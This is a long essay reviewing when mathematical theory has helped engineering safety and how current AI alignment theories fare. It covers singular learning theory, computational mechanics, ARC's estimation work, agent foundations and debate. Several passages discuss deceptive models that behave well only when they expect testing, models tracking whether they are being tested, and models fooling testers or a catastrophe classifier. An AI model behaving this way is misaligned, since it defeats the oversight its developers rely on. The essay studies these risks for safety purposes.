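In *The Mathematician*, von Neumann (1947) argued that mathematical ideas usually begin with experience, but mathematicians then develop them by mainly aesthetic standards. He warned that the further a subject gets from its source, the greater the danger that it will follow "the line of least resistance" and split into many insignificant branches. He made exceptions for subjects related to others closer to experience and for those guided by people with exceptionally good taste. Otherwise, he thought the only remedy was to bring in new ideas from experience.

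Control theory fits this warning, since theorists neglected stability margins as the subject became more mathematical and returned to them after LQG disappointed engineers. Rashevsky's work fits it too, because he chose whichever assumption gave the simplest mathematics.

But deflection theory stayed close to its empirical source. Engineers used it on real bridges and trusted it at Tacoma Narrows because it had repeatedly predicted the effects of traffic correctly. Von Neumann's warning better explains why theories become useless than why they become dangerous. He also gave counterexamples. Mathematicians developed differential geometry and group theory with no application in mind, and physicists later found both very useful, one after a decade and the other after a century, though a century is a long time to wait for a safety method.

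The mathematician Jacob Schwartz came closer to explaining Tacoma in his 1962 essay "The Pernicious Influence of Mathematics on Science". Uneasy Money's *Jack Schwartz on the Weaknesses of the Mathematical Mind* (2019) reprints long extracts. Schwartz argued that mathematics can deal with a complex situation only if, by rare good luck, the situation depends on a few simple factors. In his view, physicists learn to sense which terms are missing from an equation, while mathematicians tend to take it literally. He also thought the effort of applying a theorem makes people overlook anything that isn't a variable in it. At Tacoma, the missing variable was how the deck's twisting changed the force of the wind on it.

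Schwartz also complained that "an absurdity in uniform is far more persuasive than an absurdity unclad", and the catastrophe theory of prison riots is a good example. But he was too pessimistic in treating it as luck when a problem has only a few simple factors. Prandtl found such factors by dividing the flow into two regions, and the designers of TLS 1.3 got them by removing options from the protocol.

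Schwartz could also be wrong about the mathematics. The ergodic theorem gives conditions under which the average of repeated measurements settles down to a limit. Schwartz thought this pointless because he believed any measurement on a system in equilibrium would be constant anyway. Petersen (2018), in *Ergodic Theorems and the Basis of Science*, replies that repeated coin flips are in equilibrium and still vary. However, Petersen's main subject gives Schwartz's broader complaint some support. The original theorem assumes perfect timing, but if a scientist measures a continuously changing system with a clock that makes small random errors, there are always some quantities whose averages never settle down.

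### Why a sandwich needs no theory

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of learning for AI alignment, is more hopeful. Kosoy's *The reasonable effectiveness of mathematics* starts from the researcher Rohin Shah's question of why people would need a theory for AI when they can make a sandwich from slightly unfamiliar ingredients without one.

Kosoy answers that human instincts work well for making sandwiches but poorly for AI, and that mathematics has five advantages for unfamiliar problems. Other people can check it and build on it. It helps its users see flaws in their own reasoning. Mathematical simplicity is a better guide than instinct to which explanations are likely. Calculation gives exact numbers, and computers can run simulations.

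The evidence that written proofs, simplicity and exact numbers help is uneven. Because the security proof for the encryption scheme OCB2 was written out, researchers could trace the scheme's flaw to a single condition, but the flaw went unnoticed for 14 years. Simplicity did little for Nicolas Rashevsky's mathematical models in biology. Vanessa Kosoy, who works on AI alignment, doesn't expect exact numbers to matter much in that field, because researchers will probably know the quantities only to within a factor of ten or so.

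One mathematician objected that statements in research mathematics also depend on context, and that people misunderstand each other's definitions. Kosoy, also a mathematician, replied that it is much easier to agree on a proof than on an informal argument, and that computers can check proofs. That is true, but agreeing that a proof is valid is not enough, since the attack on WPA2 worked even though nobody found a mistake in the proof.

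Another reader brought up mathematics' weak record in biology and suggested that differential equations may suit living things less well than theoretical computer science would. Research on the nerve impulse is evidence against this. Rashevsky used differential equations, as did Hodgkin and Huxley, but only Hodgkin and Huxley measured the terms in their equations.

### Forgotten theories and forgotten experiments

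Suppose that 2 in every 100 theories prove useful, and that historians remember all of those but only 1 in 50 of the rest. Out of 1,000 theories, they would remember 20 useful ones and about 20 others. Anyone reading the histories would think that about half of all theories prove useful.

*AI Alignment Is Turning from Alchemy Into Chemistry* is an example of this selection effect. Its examples are alchemy, flying machines and neural networks, three fields that were already known to have succeeded. All three looked hopeless for a long time before they led to real results, and the essay calls such transitions the norm. Astrology and perpetual motion would have suggested a different norm. The essay itself quotes the writer Gwern on how success stories overshadow predecessors who did the same thing and were unlucky.

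Disasters are also easier to remember than ordinary outcomes. Everyone who studies bridges knows about the Tacoma Narrows collapse, but few could name the bridges that designers got right with the same theory. A list of famous cases can therefore make theory look both more useful and more dangerous than it usually is.

In *Agent foundations*, Alex_Altair (2025) defended a kind of AI alignment research that uses almost no experiments. An anonymous commenter objected that people hear about the pure mathematics that later became useful and never about the rest. Another commenter, aysja, replied that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a low success rate doesn't show how valuable the successes are, citing Galileo's and Einstein's thought experiments, information theory and Turing machines. The first commenter answered that experiments are supposed to rule ideas out, and that someone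 who can't think of a relevant experiment can't find out that a theory is wrong.

aysja is right about success rates. A method that works one time in fifty is still worth using if each success is worth a hundred times what an attempt costs. But that helps only if people can recognise the successes and drop the failures, which is often slower with theory. The Rockefeller Foundation kept paying for Rashevsky's work until 1952. Experiments aren't the only way to drop a theory, though. Doyle ended the hope of guaranteed margins for LQG with one worked example.

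### Who deserves the credit?

A further difficulty is that nobody knows precisely what would have happened without a given theory, or if it had come later. In *Is theory good or bad for AI safety?*, Vaintrob (2025) asks which parts of a mobile phone would exist without the theory of relativity, and how different biology would be if Darwin's theory had come 50 years later.

Most of the historical cases also involve several changes at once, which makes the effect of theory hard to isolate. On the western rivers, better pumps, federal research, water tests and licensed engineers all arrived within a few decades. Flutter calculations came with vibration tests, wind tunnels and regulations. Individual theorists may not have been indispensable either, since several people sometimes had the same idea, as when Lanchester, Kutta and Joukowski all arrived at circulation theories of lift.

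It is easiest to tell whether a theory caused an improvement when somebody changes one thing and keeps the rest the same. Kagel and Roth did this with the Edinburgh and Newcastle matching procedures, and Yang and colleagues did it with μP in their translation experiment. But these comparisons measured how early people made deals and how good the translations were, and it is much harder to count the accidents a theory prevented.

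People even disagree about what theorists were trying to do. Alex_Altair wrote that Alan Turing worked out the theory of computation so that people could build better computers. Two commenters replied that Turing had been solving a problem in pure mathematics, and Alex_Altair answered that the claim was only an impression. If the commenters are right, Turing's example supports doing pure mathematics more than it supports having theorists aim at a practical goal.

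When it is unclear how much credit a theory deserves, it is also hard to tell when to stop extending it. Vaintrob describes "elegance traps", in which theorists with a promising early result keep extending their programme long after it has stopped producing new ideas or uses. The spread of LQG beyond spacecraft resembles such a trap. Vaintrob also complains that funders distribute millions of dollars based on little more than the slogans "theory good" and "theory bad".

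### Physics or sociology?

Someone who compares AI with physics will find many more reasons to invest in theory than someone who compares it with sociology. The anonymous commenter under Alex_Altair's post quoted an older exchange in which one person argued that astronomers who believed in circular orbits were wrong but on the right track, because they expected a simple law. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, replied that planets are unusually easy to describe with equations, and that astronomers can't experiment on them. For questions such as what makes people happy or which new companies succeed, he thought experimenters would make progress while theorists wrote elegant equations based on unjustified simplifications.

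Ngo has since changed his mind, and wrote under the same post that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. His original point still holds, because the choice of comparison can determine the answer before anyone looks at the evidence. Another commenter, Mateusz Bagiński, suggested that theories of agents might turn out like the theory of computation, which people worked out largely on paper, or like the study of complex systems, where researchers can prove a few things and have to simulate the rest. He considered the question open.

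Comparing rival theories of the same thing partly avoids the problem. Rashevsky studied nerves, as did Hodgkin and Huxley. Rayleigh and Kutta both studied the lift on a plate, and GM sin θ and Atwood's formula both apply to HMS Captain. In each pair one theory did much better, and the field can't explain the difference. But the theories in a pair usually differ in several ways, so these comparisons don't isolate a single cause either.

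### Thirteen cases and five questions

The table scores the main cases on the five questions from the plank. Theory clearly helped in the first six cases. The last two rows list counterexamples to each condition.

| Case | Quantities measured? | Tested first? | Limits known? | System made to fit? | Users answerable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago Pile-1 | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | helped |
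| Aircraft flutter | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | helped |
| Weather forecasts since 1950 | yes | yes | partly | no | yes | helped |
| TLS 1.3 | no | yes | partly | yes | no | helped |
| Doctors' clearinghouse | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | helped a little |
| μP for neural networks | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | helped (cost, not safety) |
| HMS Captain | yes | no | no | yes | no | not used in time |
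| Steam boilers | no | partly | no | partly | partly | mostly not needed |
| Tacoma Narrows | yes | yes | no | partly | yes | misled |
| LQG control | partly | yes | no | partly | partly | misled, mostly in simulation |
| Mortgage CDOs | no | no | partly | yes | no | misled |
| Market equilibrium | no | no | yes | no | no | few predictions |
| Malaria eradication | partly | partly | no | no | no | mixed |
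| *Yes, but theory failed* | Tacoma | Tacoma, LQG | equilibrium | CDOs | Tacoma | |
| *No, but theory helped* | TLS 1.3 | none here | malaria, in some countries | weather | TLS 1.3 | |

Measurement is not essential, since the security of TLS depends on certain mathematical problems being hard and nobody can measure how hard they are. Making the system fit the theory can even do harm, as it did when banks built CDOs around the rating agencies' models. Testing beforehand is the only condition that every clear success met.

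If "partly" counts as no, testing and answerability each match the result in 11 of the 13 cases. A question answered by coin toss would match at least 11 only about 1 per cent of the time. But someone who tried 30 such questions would have a 29 per cent chance of finding at least one that did.

The scores are also less reliable than they look, because whoever fills in the table already knows how each case turned out. Deflection theory counts as tested if earlier bridges were a test, but as untested if a wind-tunnel test is required. LQG counts against testing, although engineers found the problem through tests. If "partly" counts as yes, knowing a theory's limits matches 11 cases instead of 7. The table shows that none of the five conditions guarantees success, but it can't show how much each one matters.

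### When nobody can afford to fail

Kosoy points out that engineers developed deep learning with fairly little theory and a great deal of trial and error, and could try again when something failed. The Gradient's *Shape, Symmetries, and Structure* similarly reports that mathematically principled designs have brought only marginal improvements over the past decade, while larger models and datasets have produced abilities that existing theory had not predicted. But people could not learn from failures this way if an AI system could do irreparable harm, so Kosoy thinks they will need theory to draw reliable conclusions from fewer observations.

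The first chain reaction supports this argument, and Alex_Altair cites the nuclear physicists for getting the first reactions and explosions mostly right on the first try. Steamboat builders, by contrast, had hundreds of boiler explosions to learn from. The explosions did terrible harm, but after each one thousands of people were still alive to build better boilers.

An urgent need for a theory doesn't make the theory more likely to be right, and its mistakes are harder to correct if failures can't be repeated. In 1954 American physicists expected a bomb test called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would hardly react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

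Fermi's group also relied on repetition more than the argument suggests. They took many harmless measurements on smaller stacks, and needed theory to work out what those measurements implied about a pile that could sustain a reaction. Boiler inspectors didn't have to make that inference, because they could safely test the boiler itself.

Theory therefore seems most valuable when people can run harmless trials but have to use them to predict what would happen in a situation they can't safely try. The officers of HMS Captain were in that position, but they didn't have the stability curve to help them make the prediction.

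## Which alignment theories can be tested on today's models?

AI researchers can run harmless trials on today's models. People have more reason to rely on a theory about future models if they can already test it on current ones, as Hodgkin and Huxley tested theirs on squid. Three theoretical alignment agendas can be tested this way: singular learning theory, computational mechanics, and the Alignment Research Center's attempt to calculate a network's behavior without running it. Like learning mechanics, they are theories of networks in general, so passing a test doesn't by itself make them useful for alignment.

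### Different parameters, same network

The single-parameter network that had to turn 2 into 6 multiplied its input by w, and only w = 3 was right. Suppose the network multiplies its input by a and then by b instead. Any pair whose product is 3 now works, such as 1 and 3 or 2 and 1.5, and these pairs form a curve. Every pair on the curve gives the same output for any input, so no amount of data can favor one over another. Large networks also have many different parameter settings that produce the same outputs. For example, swapping two units along with all their connections leaves the output unchanged.

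Singular learning theory, which the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, measures this freedom with a number called the learning coefficient, λ. Take all the parameter settings near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε shrinks, their volume shrinks roughly in proportion to

ε^λ

With one parameter, the loss usually rises with the square of the distance from the best value, so making ε 100 times smaller makes the range of good values 10 times narrower. The width is proportional to ε to the power ½, so λ is ½. With two parameters, a and b, the good settings form a strip along the curve. The strip becomes 10 times narrower but no shorter, so λ is still ½. If the data determined both a and b, the area of good settings would become 100 times smaller and λ would be 1. In general, λ is half the number of parameters if the data determine every one, and less if they don't.

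The theory then weighs how well a solution fits against how complex it is. For n training examples and an average loss of L, a solution's free energy is approximately

F = nL + λ ln n

Bayesian learning considers every parameter setting and weights each by how well it fits the data. It favours the solution with the lowest F. Suppose solution A has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 100, while the simpler solution B has a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 20. With 10,000 examples, F is about 5,921 for A and 5,284 for B, so the learner favours B. With a million examples it strongly favours A, because the loss term in F grows much faster than the λ term. The learner should switch abruptly from B to A at around 91,000 examples.

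### Stages of training

Someone who knows the losses and coefficients can calculate where the jump will happen, so the theory makes a real prediction. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues that verified the theory for Bayesian learning in small models. But engineers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path through the possible settings. The 2026 paper calls the theory's connection to stages in this kind of training conjectural.

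To estimate λ for a trained network, researchers nudge its parameters at random, let them move back towards a low loss, and measure how high the loss stays on average. The loss stays higher when the data constrain the network more tightly. Jesse Hoogland and colleagues estimated λ throughout the training of small transformers, the kind of network behind language models. Changes in the estimate divided training into stages, which matched changes in what the network could do. This is useful, but it is closer to explaining training afterwards than to predicting it, because the researchers did not calculate in advance when each stage would come.

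The same goes for grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, often suddenly, starts to do well on new ones. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact learning coefficients (λ) for some small networks and treats grokking as a move between solutions that fit the training data about equally well. The free energies of two equally good fits differ by the difference in λ times ln n, where n is the number of training examples. With a million examples and a difference in λ of 1, Bayesian learning would favour the simpler solution, the one with the lower λ, by a million to one. But this account came years after grokking was discovered.

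Researchers have applied λ and related measures to language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a 9-billion-parameter reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) points out that nobody in those studies independently knew how the models' components worked, so they had nothing to check the measurements against.

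Ji and colleagues therefore set up a test on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 published snapshots from its training. The task was to close nested brackets in the right order. They first removed or altered the outputs of the model's components to find out which ones it relied on for the task. Then they separately measured how tightly the loss constrained each component's parameters. If the theory is on the right track, the components that matter more should be more tightly constrained, and a component's importance and its constraint should change at the same time.

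The results were mixed. Changes in a component's importance and changes in the total curvature of its loss had a median rank correlation of 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement. But much of that correlation came from a trend shared by the whole model, and curvature is an older and simpler measure than λ. A count of the constrained directions, which is closer to λ, distinguished the components better. It followed changes in importance across the components as a group, but not the growth of components that had already joined the bracket circuit. The model also got only about 60 per cent of the closing brackets right, although 77 per cent of its errors were opening brackets that would also have been legal.

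Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual way of estimating λ in a model of this size. The standard settings move each parameter by several times its own size and change the model's predictions, so the estimate no longer describes the neighbourhood of the trained network. If researchers constrain the parameters more tightly, the estimate reflects little except the constraint. Even small experiments need some tuning. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) lists step sizes that differ by a factor of 300 between experiments, each chosen to keep the calculation stable.

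Supporters can reply that the estimates seem to work anyway. Ronan Hitchcock cited evidence that such sampling measures the geometry of very large networks, in a talk listed in the Sydney Mathematical Research Institute's late-2025 *Focus Period, ‘Mathematical Science of AI Safety’*. He called this surprising and poorly understood in theory. Ji and colleagues avoided the problem by keeping every nudge small enough to preserve the model's predictions.

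### Would a deceptive model have a different λ?

An honest model and one that behaves well only when it expects a test could reach the same training loss. Singular learning theory is relevant to safety because it predicts which one training would favour. That would be the model with the smaller learning coefficient, λ, which unfortunately needn't be the honest one.

*Patterning* (2026) applies the theory in reverse to try to shape what a network learns, since λ determines which of several equally good algorithms Bayesian learning favours. The paper on reinforcement learning extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards, and the British agency ARIA is funding further work on agents by Daniel Murfet of the research organisation Timaeus. None of this work yet provides a test for deception.

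Engineers might be able to tell from a sudden change in λ that a model had started to work differently, even if its behaviour looked the same. They would still have to find out what had changed. Simon Pepin Lehalleur, another speaker in Sydney, noted that we can't tell from the theory alone how the structure of a computation appears in the geometry of the loss. Will Troiani is trying to establish this connection by translating computer programs into geometry, but the idea that learning is sensitive to an algorithm's structure in this way is still a hypothesis.

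The theory's emphasis on training does fill a gap. *Position* (2026) argues that most work on the parts inside networks describes what a model computes without explaining why it came to compute that, and often covers only one snapshot of one model. Such work gives little guidance about the next model.

### A network that tracks what it can't see

Computational mechanics began in physics as the study of how much someone needs to remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. It makes a more specific prediction about what is inside a network.

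A simple example is a machine with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step it has an 80 per cent chance of staying in its state and a 10 per cent chance of moving to each of the others. It then prints a letter, which matches the state it is now in 80 per cent of the time and is each of the other two letters 10 per cent of the time. An observer who sees only the letters can't be sure of the state, but can work out the probability of each one. This set of probabilities is the observer's belief state.

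| Letters seen so far | State A | State B | State C |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| A, then A | 94% | 3% | 3% |
| A, then B | 30% | 62% | 8% |
| B, then A | 62% | 30% | 8% |

The belief state contains all the information in past letters that helps predict future ones. Since the three probabilities add up to 100 per cent, each belief state is a point in a triangle. Each new letter moves the point, and the points for all possible sequences can form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

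*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) describes an experiment with a machine much like this one, called Mess3. The researchers trained a transformer to predict the next letter without giving it the hidden states. They then searched its residual stream, the running total to which each layer of the network adds its output, for a two-dimensional projection that matched the belief states. They found one that closely resembled the fractal. The match tended to be closer when the loss was lower.

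The researchers could calculate the fractal from the machine without looking inside the network, so their prediction could have failed. An obvious objection is that in Mess3 the belief state and the chances of the next letter determine each other, so a network that predicts well must carry something very like the belief state near its output.

The same researchers therefore also tried a process that prints two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, whatever the first was. A network that represented only the probabilities for the next bit could represent a first bit of 0 and a first bit of 1 in the same way, but one that tracks belief states has to represent them differently. The transformer did represent them differently, although the information was spread over several layers.

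A transformer processes earlier letters in parallel, so a single layer can't update beliefs one letter at a time, as the ideal method does. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski and colleagues changed the equations to allow for this. They then predicted the distorted pattern that appears in single-layer networks, as well as which earlier letters the network attends to and by how much. This is a better test than the original one, because the theory's predictions must also match the network's departures from the ideal.

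All these experiments use processes that the researchers invented. Nobody knows the hidden process that generates human writing, so nobody can draw the predicted shape for a real language model in advance. The shape would also have an enormous number of dimensions. Ten independent machines with three states each have 59,049 joint states, and it can take 59,048 numbers to describe a single belief about which joint state they are in.

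Networks may not need so many numbers, however. If they track the ten machines separately, 20 are enough. According to the description of a project at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, networks do "decompose their world into parts" and discover abstractions. If that holds for large language models, researchers might find some of the parts without knowing the whole process.

This could matter for deception, because a model that behaves differently in tests needs some estimate of whether it is being tested, and that estimate is a belief about a hidden state. The Mess3 experiment shows that such beliefs can be visible in a network's activity. But it doesn't show how to find a particular belief in a model trained on ordinary text, or what the model would do with it.

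### Why 100,000 tests can miss a failure

Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million uses. The probability that 100,000 random tests include no such failure is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 0.905

so testers would usually see nothing wrong.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, wants to work out the failure rate from the network's structure instead. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a disaster requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, and someone can tell from the network's structure that they are independent. The probability of a disaster is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million tests, while waiting for a disaster would take about 10¹⁸.

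This estimate is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If one unusual phrase triggers all three, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times higher than the estimate. Banks that pooled mortgages had much the same problem, because defaults were not independent either.

ARC conjectures that a suitable calculation always exists. Its "matching sampling principle" is roughly that, for any kind of network, some method can estimate the average output at least as accurately as random tests that take the same time. The method may use an explanation of the network's structure, as long as the explanation isn't much longer than the list of the network's parameters. The method must also be "mechanistic", a word that ARC has not formally defined. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), ARC's Mike Winer gives the working rule, which is never to assume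 that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. A model trying to deceive its testers would exploit that assumption.

### Better than sampling, on untrained networks

For example, suppose a single unit multiplies one input by 0.6 and another by 0.8, adds the results, and replaces any negative total with zero. If the inputs are independent and each follows a standard bell curve, their weighted sum does too, because 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The unit's average output is therefore exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating that average by running the unit on 10,000 random pairs of inputs would typically give an error of about 0.006.

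Estimation gets harder in the next layer because the signals no longer follow a bell curve exactly or vary independently. ARC's method tracks their averages, variances and correlations, along with further numbers, called cumulants, that describe how the signals depart from a bell curve. Tracking more of these numbers makes the estimate more accurate but the calculation longer.

Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, proved that a network's average output can be estimated more efficiently than by random testing, which means running the network on random inputs. For a network with n units in each layer, their best method reaches a given accuracy about n times as fast as random testing, ignoring constant factors. The proof assumes that the parameters are random, the inputs follow a bell curve, the number of layers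 is fixed, the units belong to a particular class and the required accuracy is fairly high. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the method sometimes needed less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations as random testing.

It did even better on rare events. The centre's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) reports that the method sometimes came within 30 per cent of the true probability of events 100 times rarer than random testing could find with the same amount of computation. If that computation allowed a million random tests, such an event would have a probability of one in a hundred million, and the tests would miss it 99 times in 100. The method often takes longer to run than random testing, though, because the researchers made little effort to suit it to the hardware.

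The method is less accurate on deep networks than on wide ones. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the error depends on the number of layers divided by the width, which is 1/64 in their main experiment. The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest to improve the method, with at least $100,000 in prizes. The contest's first phase used networks 256 units wide and 32 layers deep, a ratio of 1/8. The second phase returned to 1/64, with networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*.

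None of these networks had been trained, so they did nothing useful or dangerous. Training makes certain complicated departures from the bell curve important, and a method that tracks only simple departures will miss them. An earlier ARC project used trained language models of one to four layers. *Low probability estimation*, a talk from October 2025, reports that methods using the models' internals beat naive sampling at estimating rare outputs. The team then moved to simpler networks to get the theory right.

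ARC hopes eventually to collect an explanation of the structure while a network trains, updating it at every step, because the explanation may be too hard to find once training is over. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no reasonably fast method can learn anything from its code beyond what it does. If a finished network were scrambled like that, studying its parameters would be hopeless.

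### What if there is nothing to explain?

Some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. It may complete "Barack" with "Obama" because the two words go together in its training text. But if ARC accepts that as a brute fact, it needs a reason not to accept "the model behaves well when people ask it to" as well, which would defeat the purpose of explaining the model's behaviour.

Winer answers that researchers can safely learn facts about the world from samples because nature has not been optimised to fool them, whereas training may have produced a model that fools them. It also helps that the fact about "Obama" is simple, while the claim about good behaviour is nearly as complicated as the model. The distinction seems reasonable, but ARC has spent little time working it out for real data.

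A reader of Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026) raised a different objection, that whether an action is aligned depends on what people wanted, what they knew and what happened to others, and none of that is in the network's parameters. Christiano doesn't expect an explanation to contain a statement like "the model is trying to take over". He hopes instead to estimate how likely it is that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident, and to see that probability jump when the model starts to misbehave. He admits that this fails if the model could also fool the investigators. ARC's plan has a similar weakness at the start, because something has to classify outputs as catastrophic, and a cleverer model might deceive that classifier.

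ARC's results don't yet apply to deception in any real model. Christiano writes that ARC can't fully explain even the simplest trained networks, including some with only a few hundred parameters. A reader replied that their own tool had done so, but its code is private. Winer concedes that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of learned structure, and that nobody has defined mathematically what it means to detect a good result that came about for the wrong reasons.

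ARC is at least clear about what would count against its approach. Winer calls continued failure on simple examples a "huge red flag". Christiano gives the most ambitious goals about a 10 per cent chance of success before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He thinks there is a significant chance that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months, which is much less time than Rashevsky's funders waited.

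Larger interpretability teams have become less ambitious about complete explanations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had turned from reverse-engineering networks to more immediate problems. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports a similar change at Anthropic, where researchers now look inside models to investigate real incidents and to catch misbehaviour that doesn't appear in the models' written reasoning. A partial explanation can be enough for that work. Christiano thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods will break down before AI is broadly superhuman, and he regards ARC's work as a backup in case they do.

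## What can theory offer for AI systems that cannot yet be tested?

The Alignment Research Center can try its methods on networks that exist. Other theorists are preparing for systems that don't exist yet, such as an agent that plans better than any person, or an AI whose work no human expert can check. They can't measure these systems, so they prove that if an agent, a debate or a controller meets certain assumptions, a good outcome follows. The usefulness of such a result depends on whether anyone will be able to tell that a real system meets those assumptions.

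### A market in unproved statements

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised agents, meaning systems that form beliefs and act on them to reach goals. FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will, comes from this field. Another of its results is about beliefs. Standard probability theory assumes that a reasoner sees every logical consequence of what it knows, so it would never be unsure about a digit of π. Real reasoners run out of time and have to guess.

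In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues set out a standard for good guesses about mathematical statements. They imagined a market where a share in a statement pays one dollar if the statement turns out to be true. Each day a reasoner sets the prices, which serve as its probabilities, and programs trade at those prices. The reasoner is a "logical inductor" if no fast trading program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

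In a long series of statements, each claiming that some distant digit of π is a 7, about one in ten should be true, and as far as anyone knows, no fast program can tell which. If the reasoner keeps pricing a share that pays $1 for a true statement at 20 cents, a trader can sell a share in each statement and make an average profit of 10 cents per share indefinitely. A logical inductor's price must therefore approach 10 cents.

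Garrabrant's group proved that a program can compute such prices. They used a fixed-point theorem, as economists did to prove that market equilibria exist. Their result has a similar weakness, because it constrains the prices only in the long run. Someone could replace the first trillion days of prices with nonsense, and the reasoner would still count as a logical inductor. But a safety engineer would want to know what a system will believe next week. The program is also far too slow to use.

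### Learning about a world too big to describe

Vanessa Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda starts from learning instead of logic. Theories of learning often assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes the world completely. This assumption fails when the world contains other agents as complicated as the learner, so Kosoy allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world and leave the rest unspecified.

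Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two slot machines. The first pays out 40 per cent of the time. The second machine's chance of paying out may change at every turn, for reasons the agent can't model, but always stays between 30 and 70 per cent. The first machine offers the better guarantee. If the second machine's range were 50 to 70 per cent, the agent should choose the second. The agent doesn't know the ranges at the start. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy gave a learning method for problems like this and proved that, for certain families of them, the agent's average payoff falls short of the best guarantee by an amount that shrinks towards zero.

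This result limits what happens in a finite time, which makes it more useful than a statement about the long run. But it assumes that the agent knows what counts as a payoff and that the agent's list of possible ranges includes the true one. It also assumes that the agent can recover from bad choices made while exploring. A bad choice of slot machine wastes one turn and leaves the same options for the next. The theorem doesn't cover mistakes that nobody can undo, which are the ones that matter most for powerful AI.

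### Is it too early for experiments?

Alex_Altair, who founded the agent-foundations group Dovetail, compares being asked about experiments to being asked why he hasn't soldered up a prototype. He can't experiment on powerful agents because they don't exist, and building one for a test would be too dangerous. He thinks current models don't show the behaviour he wants to understand. He also believes that decades of living among agents have given him enough data, but he lacks understanding, much as a mathematician may have all the axioms and still not know whether a conjecture is true. He thinks people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out the theory of computation without inventing the transistor.

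The anonymous commenter who raised the selection effect replied that both people and current models are partly agents, and that models are easy to test. The commenter asked why a theory of agency that applies to neither should apply to the first powerful AI, which may well have no separate part that holds its goals. The commenter also thought that Alex_Altair was missing some data after all, on how far real systems behave like agents.

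Alex_Altair answered that he has no theory to test yet. He had been working for a little over three years and wouldn't be surprised to need a few more. He checks his assumptions against reality as he goes, and wants a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. If the finished theory will apply to current systems, experiments on them could help to choose its assumptions now. Unlike Rashevsky, Hodgkin and Huxley took measurements before they wrote their equation.

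A few tests are already possible. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Cole Wyeth, another commenter, predicted that language models would approximate it reasonably well on sequences in their prompts, without extra training, and apparently they do. Wyeth calls the connection very loose, but the prediction was still a test because it could have failed.

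By 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had done much to start agent foundations, thought too little time remained for it to have a significant impact. David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit that has hosted Kosoy's research, called that conclusion premature. He argued that powerful AI might take longer than expected, and that methods good enough for human-level AI may fail for much more capable systems. He also thought mathematicians might be less useful in machine learning, so moving them there might gain little. He added that earlier foundational work had identified problems that experimenters now study.

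When readers asked Manheim for examples of this last point, he named research on deception and on models that pursue the wrong goal in new situations, which he traced to Goodhart's law (when people aim at a measure, it stops being a good measure). One reader objected that the early work on both was conceptual and hardly mathematical. Manheim replied that the reader was defining mathematics too narrowly. The reader seems right, and the distinction between conceptual and mathematical work matters because thinking carefully about what could go wrong takes far fewer resources than a research programme in pure mathematics.

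The field's main institution, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Garrabrant worked, turned to policy and public communication in 2024, and its agent-foundations team left. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists a grant for Kosoy's agenda as closed. But ARIA has given smaller grants, of up to £500,000 each, to Kosoy's organisation CORAL and to Dovetail, and listed both grants as active in 2026.

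### Two AI systems and a weaker judge

Debate is a method for supervising an AI whose answers people can't check directly. Two equally capable AI systems argue for opposite answers, a person or a weaker model decides who won, and training rewards the winner. *AI safety via debate* (2018), by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, explains why this might work by analogy with complexity theory, which classifies problems by how much time or memory they take to solve.

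Suppose the judge is a program that must finish in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, it can answer the questions in a class called P. If an AI gives it a proof to check, it can also answer those in NP, such as whether a large sudoku has a solution. If two AI systems argue in front of it for a polynomial number of turns, it can answer every question in PSPACE, a class that researchers believe is much larger than NP.

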